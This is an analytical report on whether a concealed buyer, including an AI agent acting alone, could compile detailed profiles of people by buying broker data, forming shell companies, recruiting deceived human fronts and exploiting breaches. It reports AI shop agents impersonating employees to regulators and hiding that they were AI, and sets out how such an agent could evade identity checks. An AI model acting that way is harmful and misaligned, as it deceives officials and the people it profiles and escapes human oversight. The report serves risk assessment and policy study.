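The team bought almost 50,000 named records in total for a little over $10,000. Sensitivity hardly affected the price, since Broker 3 charged only about two cents more per record for a list with ailments than for one with just contact details. Larger orders would have cost less per record. Broker 6's price for basic contact records fell from 20 cents each for 2,500 people to 6 cents for 100,000 and 1 cent for 1.5 million or more. Extra fields cost half a cent each.

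None of these files would meet the minimum that a near-complete profile requires for even one of the ten data classes. They gave a current address but no earlier ones, children's ages but not their names, and a diabetes indicator but no treatment record. The sellers offered more than the team took. Broker 5 listed about 740 variables and Broker 7 about 400, including birth dates, but Sherman and colleagues don't describe any field for an official identifying number.

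The contents also looked doubtful. In the file that Broker 6 sold to the US domain, 51 per cent of the supposed active-duty personnel were women, compared with about 17 per cent in the real forces, and 72 per cent were Republicans, compared with 34 per cent in surveys. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker had drawn on an unrepresentative part of the forces. Another possible explanation is that many people on the list did not serve. In the file sold to the .asia domain, 52 per cent of the religion entries were blank, and some entries on the number of children contradicted entries on their ages.

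A collector who wanted data on everyone in a chosen group would also face gaps in coverage. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty personnel. Broker 4 claimed to have data on 587,595 of them, and Broker 6 had email addresses for 107,372, so buying everything from either broker would still leave out most of the group.

### The brokers that did not sell

Nine of the 12 brokers sold the team nothing. Two turned it down because it was unverified. Broker 2 said it worked only with verified companies, to prevent fraud. Broker 5 objected that the team had no website and no sign of a legitimate organisation behind it, and wanted proof that the team's plans were not "illegal or nefarious". It also asked whether the team would publish the research and who else would see the data.

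Three more sales failed because of the sellers, for other reasons. Broker 1 stopped replying after the team accidentally used a credit card that a bank had flagged for unrelated fraud. Broker 8, which sells location data, seemed open to tracking military personnel during a call, then stopped responding without explanation. Broker 9, also a location seller, refused to supply data around military bases, schools, hospitals and other sensitive places, or to pick out soldiers for the team.

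The team withdrew in the other four cases, after Brokers 10 and 11 required non-disclosure agreements, Broker 7 asked for a tax form, and Broker 12 insisted on a phone call. It is not known whether these four would have sold the data. Of the eight brokers that decided the outcome themselves, three sold and five did not, a higher failure rate than accounts of the study usually convey.

Even the three brokers that sold data had some checks, but they dropped them easily. Broker 3 asked for a sample of the planned mailing, then withdrew the request when the team explained that it would not contact anyone. Broker 4 wanted to verify the team's identity by phone but waived this when the team agreed to pay by wire instead of credit card. Sherman and colleagues conclude that, for some brokers, verification is more about getting paid than knowing the customer.

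Some brokers limited what they sold rather than who could buy it. Broker 6 never questioned the team's identity, but it had an internal ban on selling health data about military staff. Broker 4 withheld income and credit fields from the .asia buyer because it could not vet the company. It sold the other fields and asked why the team did not take 100,000 records at once.

These refusals would slow a concealed buyer down but probably would not keep them from getting ordinary marketing data. The brokers' lists overlap, so a buyer turned away by Broker 2 can get mostly the same records from Broker 6. Location data may be harder to buy. The team bought none, and neither of the two location sellers it spoke to completed a sale.

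### How far the Duke result carries

The team did not conceal its identity very well. It wrote Duke's postal address on its invoices, and the university made the wire transfers under its own name. Broker 4 asked the team to confirm the Duke billing address. The .asia website also stated the Duke affiliation, although Sherman and colleagues have no evidence that any seller looked at it. The university gave the team two advantages that a shell company would lack. Its well-known name may have reassured any broker that noticed it, and a bank had already vetted it as a customer.

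In another respect the team was at a disadvantage, because it had no approval to use deception and so answered questions truthfully, and in the first round it had no company or website to show. Broker 5 objected to exactly these gaps. A dishonest buyer might therefore have got further than Duke did if it could form and run a registered company.

The study also covers purchases from only three sellers, the largest of which was 15,000 records. A salesman would presumably welcome an order for 100,000 people, as Broker 4's question suggests, but the firm might well send an order for 200 million to its lawyers. The team did not keep buying for months, as a collector would have to, because the definition of a near-complete profile treats entries on addresses, finances and work as out of date after three months.

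### Criminals who posed as customers

Two older cases involve buyers who lied, and both concern look-up services that held Social Security numbers.

ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta, sold records to more than 50,000 businesses. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring*, fraudsters used stolen identities to create seemingly legitimate businesses and opened about 50 accounts. The Los Angeles Business Journal found in court documents that one of these accounts was open by October 2002. ChoicePoint first noticed possible fraud in October 2004, so the scheme ran for at least two years. According to the company's account in Insurance Journal (2005), the fraudsters obtained names, addresses, Social Security or driving-licence numbers, property records and sometimes abbreviated credit reports.

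ChoicePoint told the police, who asked it to delay any announcement. In February 2005 the company notified about 148,000 people, according to Pinsent Masons' *Data thief faces more charges and years in prison*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, later put the number at more than 163,000, and FTC records link the breach to at least 800 cases of identity theft.

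The FTC charged that ChoicePoint did little real vetting of its customers. It said the company had accepted applicants who lied about their credentials and gave rented mailboxes as business addresses, and that supposedly separate companies had applied from fax machines in public shops. It also said ChoicePoint did not tighten its procedures even after subpoenas alerted it to fraud going back to 2001. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an earlier scheme in which a woman posing as an estate agent opened accounts with several data firms, including ChoicePoint and Equifax.

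The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that a court sentenced one member of the later ring to 16 months in prison and that prosecutors then brought 22 more charges against him. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million in redress. The settlement also required the company to verify business customers, visit some of their premises and submit to outside audits until 2026.

Hieu Minh Ngo, who ran an identity-theft business from his home in Vietnam, gained access to personal records in a similar way. He emailed Court Ventures, a Californian records company, posing as a private detective in Singapore who needed to do background checks. After he supplied falsified credentials, the company gave him access at 12 cents a search, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Imprisoned identity fraud kingpin shares secrets* (2016). The records he searched belonged largely to a different firm, US Info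 Search. The two companies had a contract giving each one's customers access to the other's data, according to Krebs on Security, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. US Info Search was therefore relying on Court Ventures' vetting, so passing that one weak check gave Ngo access to both companies' databases.

Ngo could look up most American adults, but there is no sign that he copied the whole database, so the common description of the case as the theft of 200 million identities overstates it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison* gives 200 million as the number of Americans whose data he offered access to. More than 1,300 customers made over three million queries through his websites. A query could expose several people. When Krebs (2014) searched for his own name, he got pages of results with at least ten records on each.

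Ngo's websites operated from 2007 to 2013. Krebs, a journalist, first described the service publicly in November 2011, but Ngo kept his access for about another year. Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012, and Ngo kept paying for searches by wire from a bank in Singapore for about ten months afterwards, according to Krebs on Security. In a statement carried by Krebs on Security, Experian said it learned of the resale from the US Secret Service and then stopped reselling the data. An undercover agent lured Ngo to Guam with an offer of more records, and a judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison.

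Both cases support the claim that a concealed buyer can get official numbers from a look-up service and keep that access for years. But the cases are old, and vetting may have improved since. The Duke team did not test this kind of seller. Only impostors who were discovered appear in the known cases, so these cases are little evidence of how many others sellers turned away or never discovered.

The criminals in these cases drew attention by using or selling the identities, which produced victims, complaints and, in Ngo's case, tax fraud worth $65 million. A collector who only stored the records would leave far fewer traces outside the seller's logs, though those logs might still expose the collector. Search accounts suit a buyer with one target, or perhaps 100,000 targets, but copying the records of a whole country this way would take hundreds of millions of searches.

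### Federal law on who may buy

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is the only broad federal rule that requires a seller to ask what the data are for. A seller may provide a consumer report only to someone with a permissible purpose, such as deciding on a loan, an insurance policy, a tenancy or, with the person's consent, a job. The seller must have reasonable procedures for verifying who a new customer is and how it intends to use the report. Obtaining a report under false pretences is a crime.

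The act covers reports that companies compile for such decisions, but most marketing files fall outside it. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, found that only about 4 per cent of the brokers on California's official register declared themselves subject to the act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's abandoned proposal would have brought many more brokers under it.

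Two newer federal rules concern foreign buyers. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars brokers from selling or otherwise providing sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to anyone those countries control. A company counts as controlled if people or firms based in one of these countries own at least 20 per cent of it, or if it acts under their direction. The act's long list of sensitive data includes health, precise location, private messages and membership of the armed forces.

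The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries. It covers precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, and identifying numbers and similar identifiers for more than 100,000 people. There is no minimum for sensitive data that a seller markets as relating to government or military staff. The thresholds apply even if the seller has removed the names. However, a list of only names, addresses, phone numbers and emails does not count, so the rule largely excludes the cheapest product on the market.

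Neither rule would clearly have stopped Duke's purchases through the .asia domain. Singapore is not on either list, so a Singaporean firm with no tie to a listed country may still buy. If the Justice Department's rule covers the data, the American seller must require such a buyer to agree by contract not to pass the data on to a listed country, but a concealed buyer would presumably sign.

### Deletion in California and how brokers comply

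California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to register with the state and lets residents ask all of them to delete their data through one website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The platform opened to residents in January 2026. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process the requests and check the platform for new ones every 45 days. The duty covers financial, health, location and behavioural data, as well as inferences brokers have drawn from them. Brokers that register late or fail to delete on time face fines of $200 a day, and independent audits begin in 2028.

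Deletion matters more to a collector than any check on buyers, because a deleted record can't be sold to anyone, honest or not. But only Californians can use the deletion platform, and they must request deletion. Some data are exempt, including data that certain federal laws already govern. Companies that are not brokers, or that never registered, would still hold other records.

Brokers' behaviour before the platform opened gives reason for doubt. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the websites of all 522 registered brokers in 2025, before and after a legal deadline for publishing how many privacy requests they had received. After the deadline, 9 per cent had published everything the law required and 45 per cent had published nothing. The researchers call for penalties because California sets no fine for failing to publish the figures.

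The researchers also examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests, and weighted the results to represent the whole register. They estimated that 43 per cent gave people no way to exercise all their rights and 37 per cent demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it, with some overlap. One broker made a person solve eight puzzles in a row to opt out. Van Kempen and colleagues, who made their own requests to brokers, point out that using these privacy rights can create new privacy risks.

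Brokers that published figures reported better results, fulfilling more than 80 per cent of most kinds of request, but these figures are not always reliable. When Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 457 brokers' published figures with what the same firms later told the state, only 27 matched exactly.

California's privacy agency has become more active in 2026, announcing a new round of actions against data brokers in January and fining the carmaker Ford $375,703 in March for making people verify their identity before it would stop selling their data. These measures concern registration and consumer requests, not whether a seller knew who its customer was. Brokers must now also tell the state whether they sell to foreign actors, governments or developers of generative AI, and 32 said that they sell to AI developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*. But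 a broker deceived by a front company would unknowingly give a wrong answer.

Only four states regulate brokers this way. A bill House Republicans proposed in April 2026 would override state privacy laws and would not let individuals sue.

### The European Union

The GDPR has no special category for data brokers, but it binds both sides of a sale, so seller and buyer each need a legal basis. The buyer must also normally tell people within a month that it has their data. A concealed buyer could hardly notify 100,000 people and stay concealed, so it would almost certainly be breaking the law from the start.

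Enforcement is much weaker than the law's text. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that European authorities investigate brokers case by case, without systematic oversight, and that the secrecy of the trade hampers them. Some legal scholars think brokers' business models are incompatible with the GDPR altogether. The law makes large purchases of named data riskier and probably rarer in Europe, but no regulator checks a sale before it goes through.

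### A domestic company with a hidden controller

Suppose a company registered in Delaware orders records on 100,000 Americans without revealing who really controls it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies if the company orders credit reports, no matter who controls it, but generally does not apply if it orders a marketing list.

How the two rules on foreign buyers apply depends on who controls the company. If a Chinese agency directs it, the 2024 act forbids the sale even though the company is American. The act does not specify what a broker must do to find out who directs a buyer. The Justice Department's rule normally treats a company organised in the United States as American, so the purchase may be lawful under that rule. The company would break the rule when it gave the data to its controller, after the seller's involvement had ended.

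Neither rule applies if the controller is an American criminal or an AI system acting alone with no link to a listed country, because both rules define control through those countries and the people and companies tied to them. The Delete Act would take Californians who had requested deletion off the list, but it would not stop the sale.

That leaves ordinary fraud law, under which prosecutors charged Ngo. It punishes a buyer who lies to get the data, but usually only after somebody has noticed. It also doesn't apply if the buyer has no need to lie. Broker 6, for example, sold just over 5,000 named records to the buyer using the .asia domain without asking what they were for.

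## Whether an AI system could run the company that buys

Marketing brokers vet their customers so lightly that a small registered company with a website and a way to pay could probably buy lists from several of them. An AI agent can write that company's emails, but it is less clear whether an agent could also register the company, put a person's name on its documents and open its bank account without a human partner.

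### What the company needs

The table separates tasks an agent can do itself from those that need a person. That person may be willing or deceived. "Deceived" here means taking part without knowing who runs the company or what it is for.

| Requirement | What an AI agent can do | Who else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Fill in forms, write to firms that set up companies | Usually a human signatory, willing or deceived |
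| Responsible person on paper | Recruit one | A human, willing or deceived |
| Bank account | Prepare the application | A human whose identity the bank verifies |
| Other means of payment | Hold a cryptocurrency wallet, spend from a card | Nobody for the wallet, a human or company account holder for the card |
| Contracts | Negotiate and accept terms | Nobody, unless the seller wants a named signatory |
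| Correspondence and website | All of it | Nobody |
| Voice call | Hold the conversation | Usually nobody |
| Video call or office visit | Little that is reliable | A human, willing or deceived |

An AI system could make contracts for the company in nearly every American state. These states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract that binds the company using it, even if no person reviews what the software does.

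Video calls are harder to fake, although fake ones have fooled people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Human criminals planned that fraud, and they had to deceive only one victim for a short time. A company that buys data for months may have to show the same fake director on many calls.

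So the company mainly lacks a person who can pass identity checks. Criminals have long recruited such people through fake job offers, and police call those who pass on money through their own accounts "money mules". A person deceived this way has a real passport and a face that matches it, so an identity check may correctly confirm who they are without showing who controls the company.

### Getting a company without showing identification

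Many people pay a specialist firm to set up a company for them. International rules require these firms to identify their clients. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms do so. Posing by email as 21 fictitious consultants, they made 7,466 approaches to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking for a company and what documents they would need to show. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification. This includes the 22 per cent that asked for none, while the rest of the 48 per cent would have accepted an uncertified copy of an identity document.

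Most firms did not reply, so a customer's chance of success per email was much lower than 22 per cent. A later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), gives the outcomes for all approaches and compares them with a second round in 2020–21. (It counts 7,146 approaches in the first round, a little below the original report.)

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
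|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers turn the last row into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for identification:

count = 1 ÷ share of approaches that produce such an offer

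The count was about 11 in the first round and 10 in the second. The researchers warn against reading much into the change, because they drew up a different list of firms the second time.

In the first round, customers had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens but only about 10 in rich OECD countries. American firms ignored 78 per cent of the emails. Of the 660 American replies, however, 274 (more than 40 per cent) offered a company without requiring identification.

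Firms also largely ignored warning signs. They were less likely to answer a customer who seemed linked to terrorism, but one firm offered to form such a customer's company anonymously for an extra $25. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, and offering to pay extra made them less likely to demand certified documents.

An agent could carry out this whole exchange, which consists of short emails. It can send a thousand of them with almost no effort, so a success rate of one in ten would hardly slow it down. But the experiment only recorded whether firms offered to set up a company, and a firm that offers by email might still ask for a passport before filing the papers. The second round also ended before chatbots that write fluent business letters became common, and nobody has repeated it since to see whether firms have grown more suspicious.

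### Who has to name a company's owner

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 briefly required most small companies in the United States to report their owners and controllers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Its supporters said this would help the authorities uncover the abuse of shell companies, as Leddy writes in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. Reporting began in January 2024.

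The requirement to report beneficial owners lasted little more than a year for American companies. An interim rule exempted them in March 2025, and the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already filed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not name American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The law firm Butler Snow cautions that domestic companies may not be permanently free of the requirement. The act remains law, so a later administration could presumably narrow the exemption.

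This change makes a concealed buyer harder to catch after a purchase but does little to help it buy data. Data brokers never had access to the FinCEN database, so they could not have used it to vet customers. But an investigator who traced a suspicious purchase to a Delaware company could have searched the database for the people behind it. Those people might have lied in the company's filing, but lying was a crime, and even a false filing would have given the investigator a name to pursue.

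European countries kept their registers, but a register is reliable only if someone checks the entries. Findley and colleagues found a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven", on the British register because nobody had verified what people submitted. Since November 2025 the United Kingdom has required new directors and controllers to verify their identity, and it gave existing ones about a year to do so. Verification should stop an AI system from inventing a director, but not from recruiting a real person.

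### Bank accounts and payments by agents

In the Duke University purchases, one broker dropped its request for a verification call once the team agreed to pay by wire transfer. The broker in effect relied on the bank to verify the customer, so the bank's checks may matter more than the broker's.

US banks have to check more than company registries do. Under a Treasury rule that has applied since 2018, a bank that takes on a company as a customer must generally identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of it and verify their identities. It must do the same for one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, who cannot be an AI system.

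Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks, this time by forming real shell companies, some designed to look risky, and asking for corporate accounts. The test covered 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2021). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless companies when deciding whether to reply, offer an account or identify the owner. The amount of money on offer also made little difference.

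This insensitivity to risk undermines rules that require banks to check riskier customers more closely, but it doesn't mean an AI system could easily open an account. A bank that asks every applicant for a certified passport, regardless of risk, still stops any applicant without one.

Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let AI agents spend money in April 2025, and Google followed in September with its Agent Payments Protocol. In all of these, a person or business authorises the agent to spend from their existing account, usually within limits, and the agent does not get an account of its own. Google's protocol adds a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, which can help settle who is at fault when a purchase goes wrong. Responsibility may fall on the account holder, the merchant or a payment company, but never on the agent.

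Cryptocurrency is the exception, since software can create a wallet and hold its key without giving anyone's name. But the seller has to accept it, and the brokers in the Duke study took ordinary bank transfers. The wallet also needs funds, and exchanges that convert ordinary money to cryptocurrency generally have to identify their customers. An agent that earned cryptocurrency directly would avoid that check.

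### Companies with no human members

Some legal scholars think a company could operate without human members. The American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed doing this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners are called members. The founder sets up an LLC and writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, requiring the company to do whatever a certain piece of software determines. The founder then transfers the software to the company and resigns as its only member. The LLC remains a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, with software making its decisions. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that current law already permits this.

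Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. He also argues that governments could not contain them, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another.

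In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. He argues that legislatures wrote LLC laws for businesses with people in them, and that courts would not read those laws as indirectly granting legal personhood to machines. Many statutes support him in the simplest case, where a company has no members. The uniform LLC act, a model that many states have adopted in some form, dissolves such a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Supporters of Bayern's reading can reply that much of the act is default rules, which an operating agreement may change.

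Bayern (2019) has a stronger argument about companies that keep a human member with no power. He asks what difference it makes if the one person who could change the agreement has promised by contract not to. He adds that one permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. Scherer's objection is much weaker here because the company has a member. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

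The dispute matters less to a concealed buyer of data than its participants suggest. A memberless company would still have to name an individual to open an American bank account, and it would look odd to anyone who examined it, whereas a company with one passive human owner looks like millions of others. Scherer's argument would help only after somebody had challenged the company in court, and the company could have bought its data by then. LoPucki's point that governments do not know who controls companies is more relevant, and the Treasury's decision to delete its ownership records has strengthened it.

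### Agents that have run real businesses

Law and paperwork aside, the agent would have to be competent enough to run a company. The longest public series of tests comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original premise as an agent running a business with no human input, but in practice people have supplied a good deal of it.

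Project Vend began in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage stock, set prices and try to avoid bankruptcy. The model lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Results improved in the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent became reliable at finding suppliers and setting prices that left a margin, and it rarely had a losing week. Requiring it to follow a checklist before quoting a price helped a lot. Adding a second agent as chief executive did not help much, because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

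The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. The shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a staff member had become chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters who took over as testers manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, and it never let the shopkeeper make payments without a human check.

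The trials of 2026 gave agents more freedom. In San Francisco, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a store at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, advertised for staff and hired two people. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone, paid them and applied for credit, according to bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

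By April the store had lost about $13,000. Luna had failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to call in an employee at the last minute. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of an attendance policy it had written. By September the store was still losing money fast, and a visiting reporter found no customers there.

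An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, ran a café in Stockholm with similar results. Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona had secured the permits, found suppliers and recruited the staff. Daily Sabah reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and then 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

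These blunders are fairly weak evidence about how well an AI system could run a company that only buys data. Such a company doesn't need customers or profit, and it has no stock to give away. It has to find sellers, write to them, agree on a price and keep the files, and these tasks are close to the ones the agents did best. Some of the agents' weaknesses could still cause problems. An agent that forgets its own policy may also forget what it told a broker, and one that believes whatever a customer says could pay for worthless lists.

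Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, but when one remarked that Luna's camera was off, it admitted that it had no face. Agents can already mislead officials and recruit by voice, but these agents did not maintain a consistent false identity under questioning.

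The trials are good evidence that an agent could do most of the daily work for a human who owns a company, but almost no evidence that it could take the hardest step, obtaining a company on its own. An established company backed every agent. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), a co-founder told Business Insider that Andon Labs had helped with signing the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. Andon Labs also legally employed the staff and provided the card.

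### How long people have kept up false identities

For years, North Korea's government has sent technology workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, an unusually well-documented example of business deception at a distance. The workers have passed background checks and video interviews, and their salaries help fund the state.

Some of these schemes lasted for years. Christina Chapman, an American, helped such workers from her home in Arizona as part of a scheme that ran from 2020 to 2023. It used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. In another case, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans with a conspiracy that allegedly lasted about six years and earned at least $88 million.

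Other schemes failed quickly. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean who had passed four video interviews with a stolen identity and an altered photograph. He started loading malicious software almost as soon as he received his laptop, so the company's staff cut it off within about half an hour of the first suspicious activity. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Court cases show that such deception can last for years, but not how often it does, because they overrepresent the schemes that lasted.

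The longer schemes depended on people in the United States. Chapman received the employers' laptops and kept them running in her house so that the workers appeared to be in the country. In a case that prosecutors announced in June 2025, American helpers set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the workers look like staff of legitimate businesses. An AI system acting alone would need the same kind of help from people it had paid or deceived.

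A data buyer would have an easier time than these workers in one respect, because a buyer sends money and receives a file, while an employee deals with colleagues every day and has to produce work that somebody checks. AI has already made the employee's part easier, too. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its models to pass technical interviews and do their jobs, even though some could not write basic code or professional English on their own.

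Whether the collector needs a company, and how large a one, depends on how many people it wants to profile. For one person it may not need a company, since people-search sites sell reports to individuals who pay by card. For a group of 100,000, one small company with a bank account might be enough to buy the marketing data, if a human had opened the account. Data on a whole country would require very large contracts, renewed every few months to keep the profiles current. Sellers would probably want to meet somebody before signing contracts of that size, and a deceived director would have many more chances to wonder who they were working for.

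## What large data breaches have yielded, and what limits them

A collector can't buy everything that a near-complete profile needs, because nobody sells stored messages and real diagnoses are sold without names. The LessWrong essay on privacy suggests hacking the data centres instead. Thieves have taken data on hundreds of millions of people, but rarely through the kind of break-in the essay seems to imply, where one hack opens everything in the building.

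### What an intruder can reach

Many organisations share the servers in a data centre. A hospital and a bank may rent space on the same machine, but neither can read the other's files. The cloud provider's software gives each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and checks that the account making each request for stored data has permission to read it. A stolen disk would typically hold encrypted fragments of many customers' files. Thieves therefore usually enter through an account, an application or a supplier, and can take whatever data it has access to.

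In 2024 thieves stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data in the cloud. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* describes over 165 victim organisations and billions of stolen records. According to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, the thieves used customers' passwords, which malicious software had collected from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. The campaign was therefore closer to 165 separate break-ins than to a single one. Snowflake had nearly 10,000 customers at the time, so the campaign affected fewer than 2 per cent of them.

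The separation between customers' data does sometimes fail. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge proofs of identity and read email at 22 organisations. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board counted just over 500 individual victims, but the key could have given access to many more accounts. This is the best precedent for the scenario in the LessWrong essay, although the hackers used the key only on chosen targets.

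An intruder's reach inside one organisation depends on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that programs in one part cannot reach databases in another. Equifax had little segmentation when intruders entered in 2017 through a website where people disputed errors in their credit reports. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the intruders found unencrypted passwords there and went from the website's three databases to 48 unrelated ones.

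Change Healthcare, which processes about half of all American medical claims, had similar trouble in 2024. The Iowa Attorney General's *Petition*, the opening document of a lawsuit, alleges that an intruder started from a low-level support account and created administrator accounts. But UnitedHealth, Change's parent company, found no sign that the intruder had reached its other businesses, according to its chief executive's statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change as soon as it discovered the attack, but the intruder had already had nine days to spread.

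Encryption stops fewer thefts than one might expect. A stolen encrypted disk is useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But a bank's application has to decrypt a balance to show it to the customer, so an intruder who controls the application can read the balance too. Limiting the keys each program may use confines the damage to the data that the compromised program handles. End-to-end encryption protects messages much better, because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so an intruder who breaks into the company carrying the messages can't read them.

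Multi-factor authentication can make a stolen password useless by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The affected Snowflake accounts did not require it, and some passwords had not changed in four years, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. Change's remote-access portal also lacked it. A company can also cap how much data one account may read. Equifax had no such cap, and the intruders ran about 9,000 database queries, far more than normal work required.

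Logs record who read what, but they can't help stop a theft unless someone monitors them. Equifax used its logs to reconstruct the theft afterwards. The US State Department discovered the 2023 email theft because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and had set up an alert.

### Six large thefts

The table adds three cases to those of Equifax, Change and Snowflake's customers. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept files on people who had background checks for government work. National Public Data was a small Florida broker that sold background checks. Coupang is South Korea's largest online shop, and investigators there blamed a former employee who had taken a signing key. The table lists a class of data if the thieves got any part of it.

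| Breach | People affected | Data classes exposed | Time until discovery | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM (2015) | 21.5 million | Identity, address history, family, finances, work, health | About a year | OPM |
| Equifax (2017) | About 148 million | Identity, address history, a few card numbers | 76 days | GAO, House Oversight Committee |
| Change Healthcare (2024) | 192.7 million | Identity, health, finances | 9 days | Iowa Attorney General |
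| Snowflake's customers (2024) | Total unknown, about 110 million at AT&T | Communications, location, finances, work | 5 days at AT&T | Justice Department, AT&T |
| National Public Data (2024) | 1.3 million by its own report, probably far more | Identity, address history | Unclear, confirmed after about eight months | Maine's attorney general |
| Coupang (2025) | 33.7 million accounts | Identity, address history, purchases | About five months | South Korean government |

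The OPM total comes from OPM (2015). The agency noticed the theft while investigating a different one. Equifax's figure rose twice after the first announcement, and the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* puts the final count at 56 per cent of American adults.

The shortest discovery times are poor evidence of good defence, because in those cases the intruders revealed themselves. Change noticed its intruder after nine days because the intruder locked the company's systems to demand a ransom. AT&T learned of its loss on 19 April 2024, when a thief claimed to have the data, according to IoT World Today's *AT&T Cyberattack Impacts Call, Text Data of Wireless Customers*. According to the company's stock-market filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the copying lasted from 14 to 25 April, so it apparently continued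 for six days after the thief's claim. A collector who wanted only the data would have no reason to announce the theft. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that intruders in the cases it handled in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in its previous report, but that sample excludes intruders who were never detected.

### Rows and people

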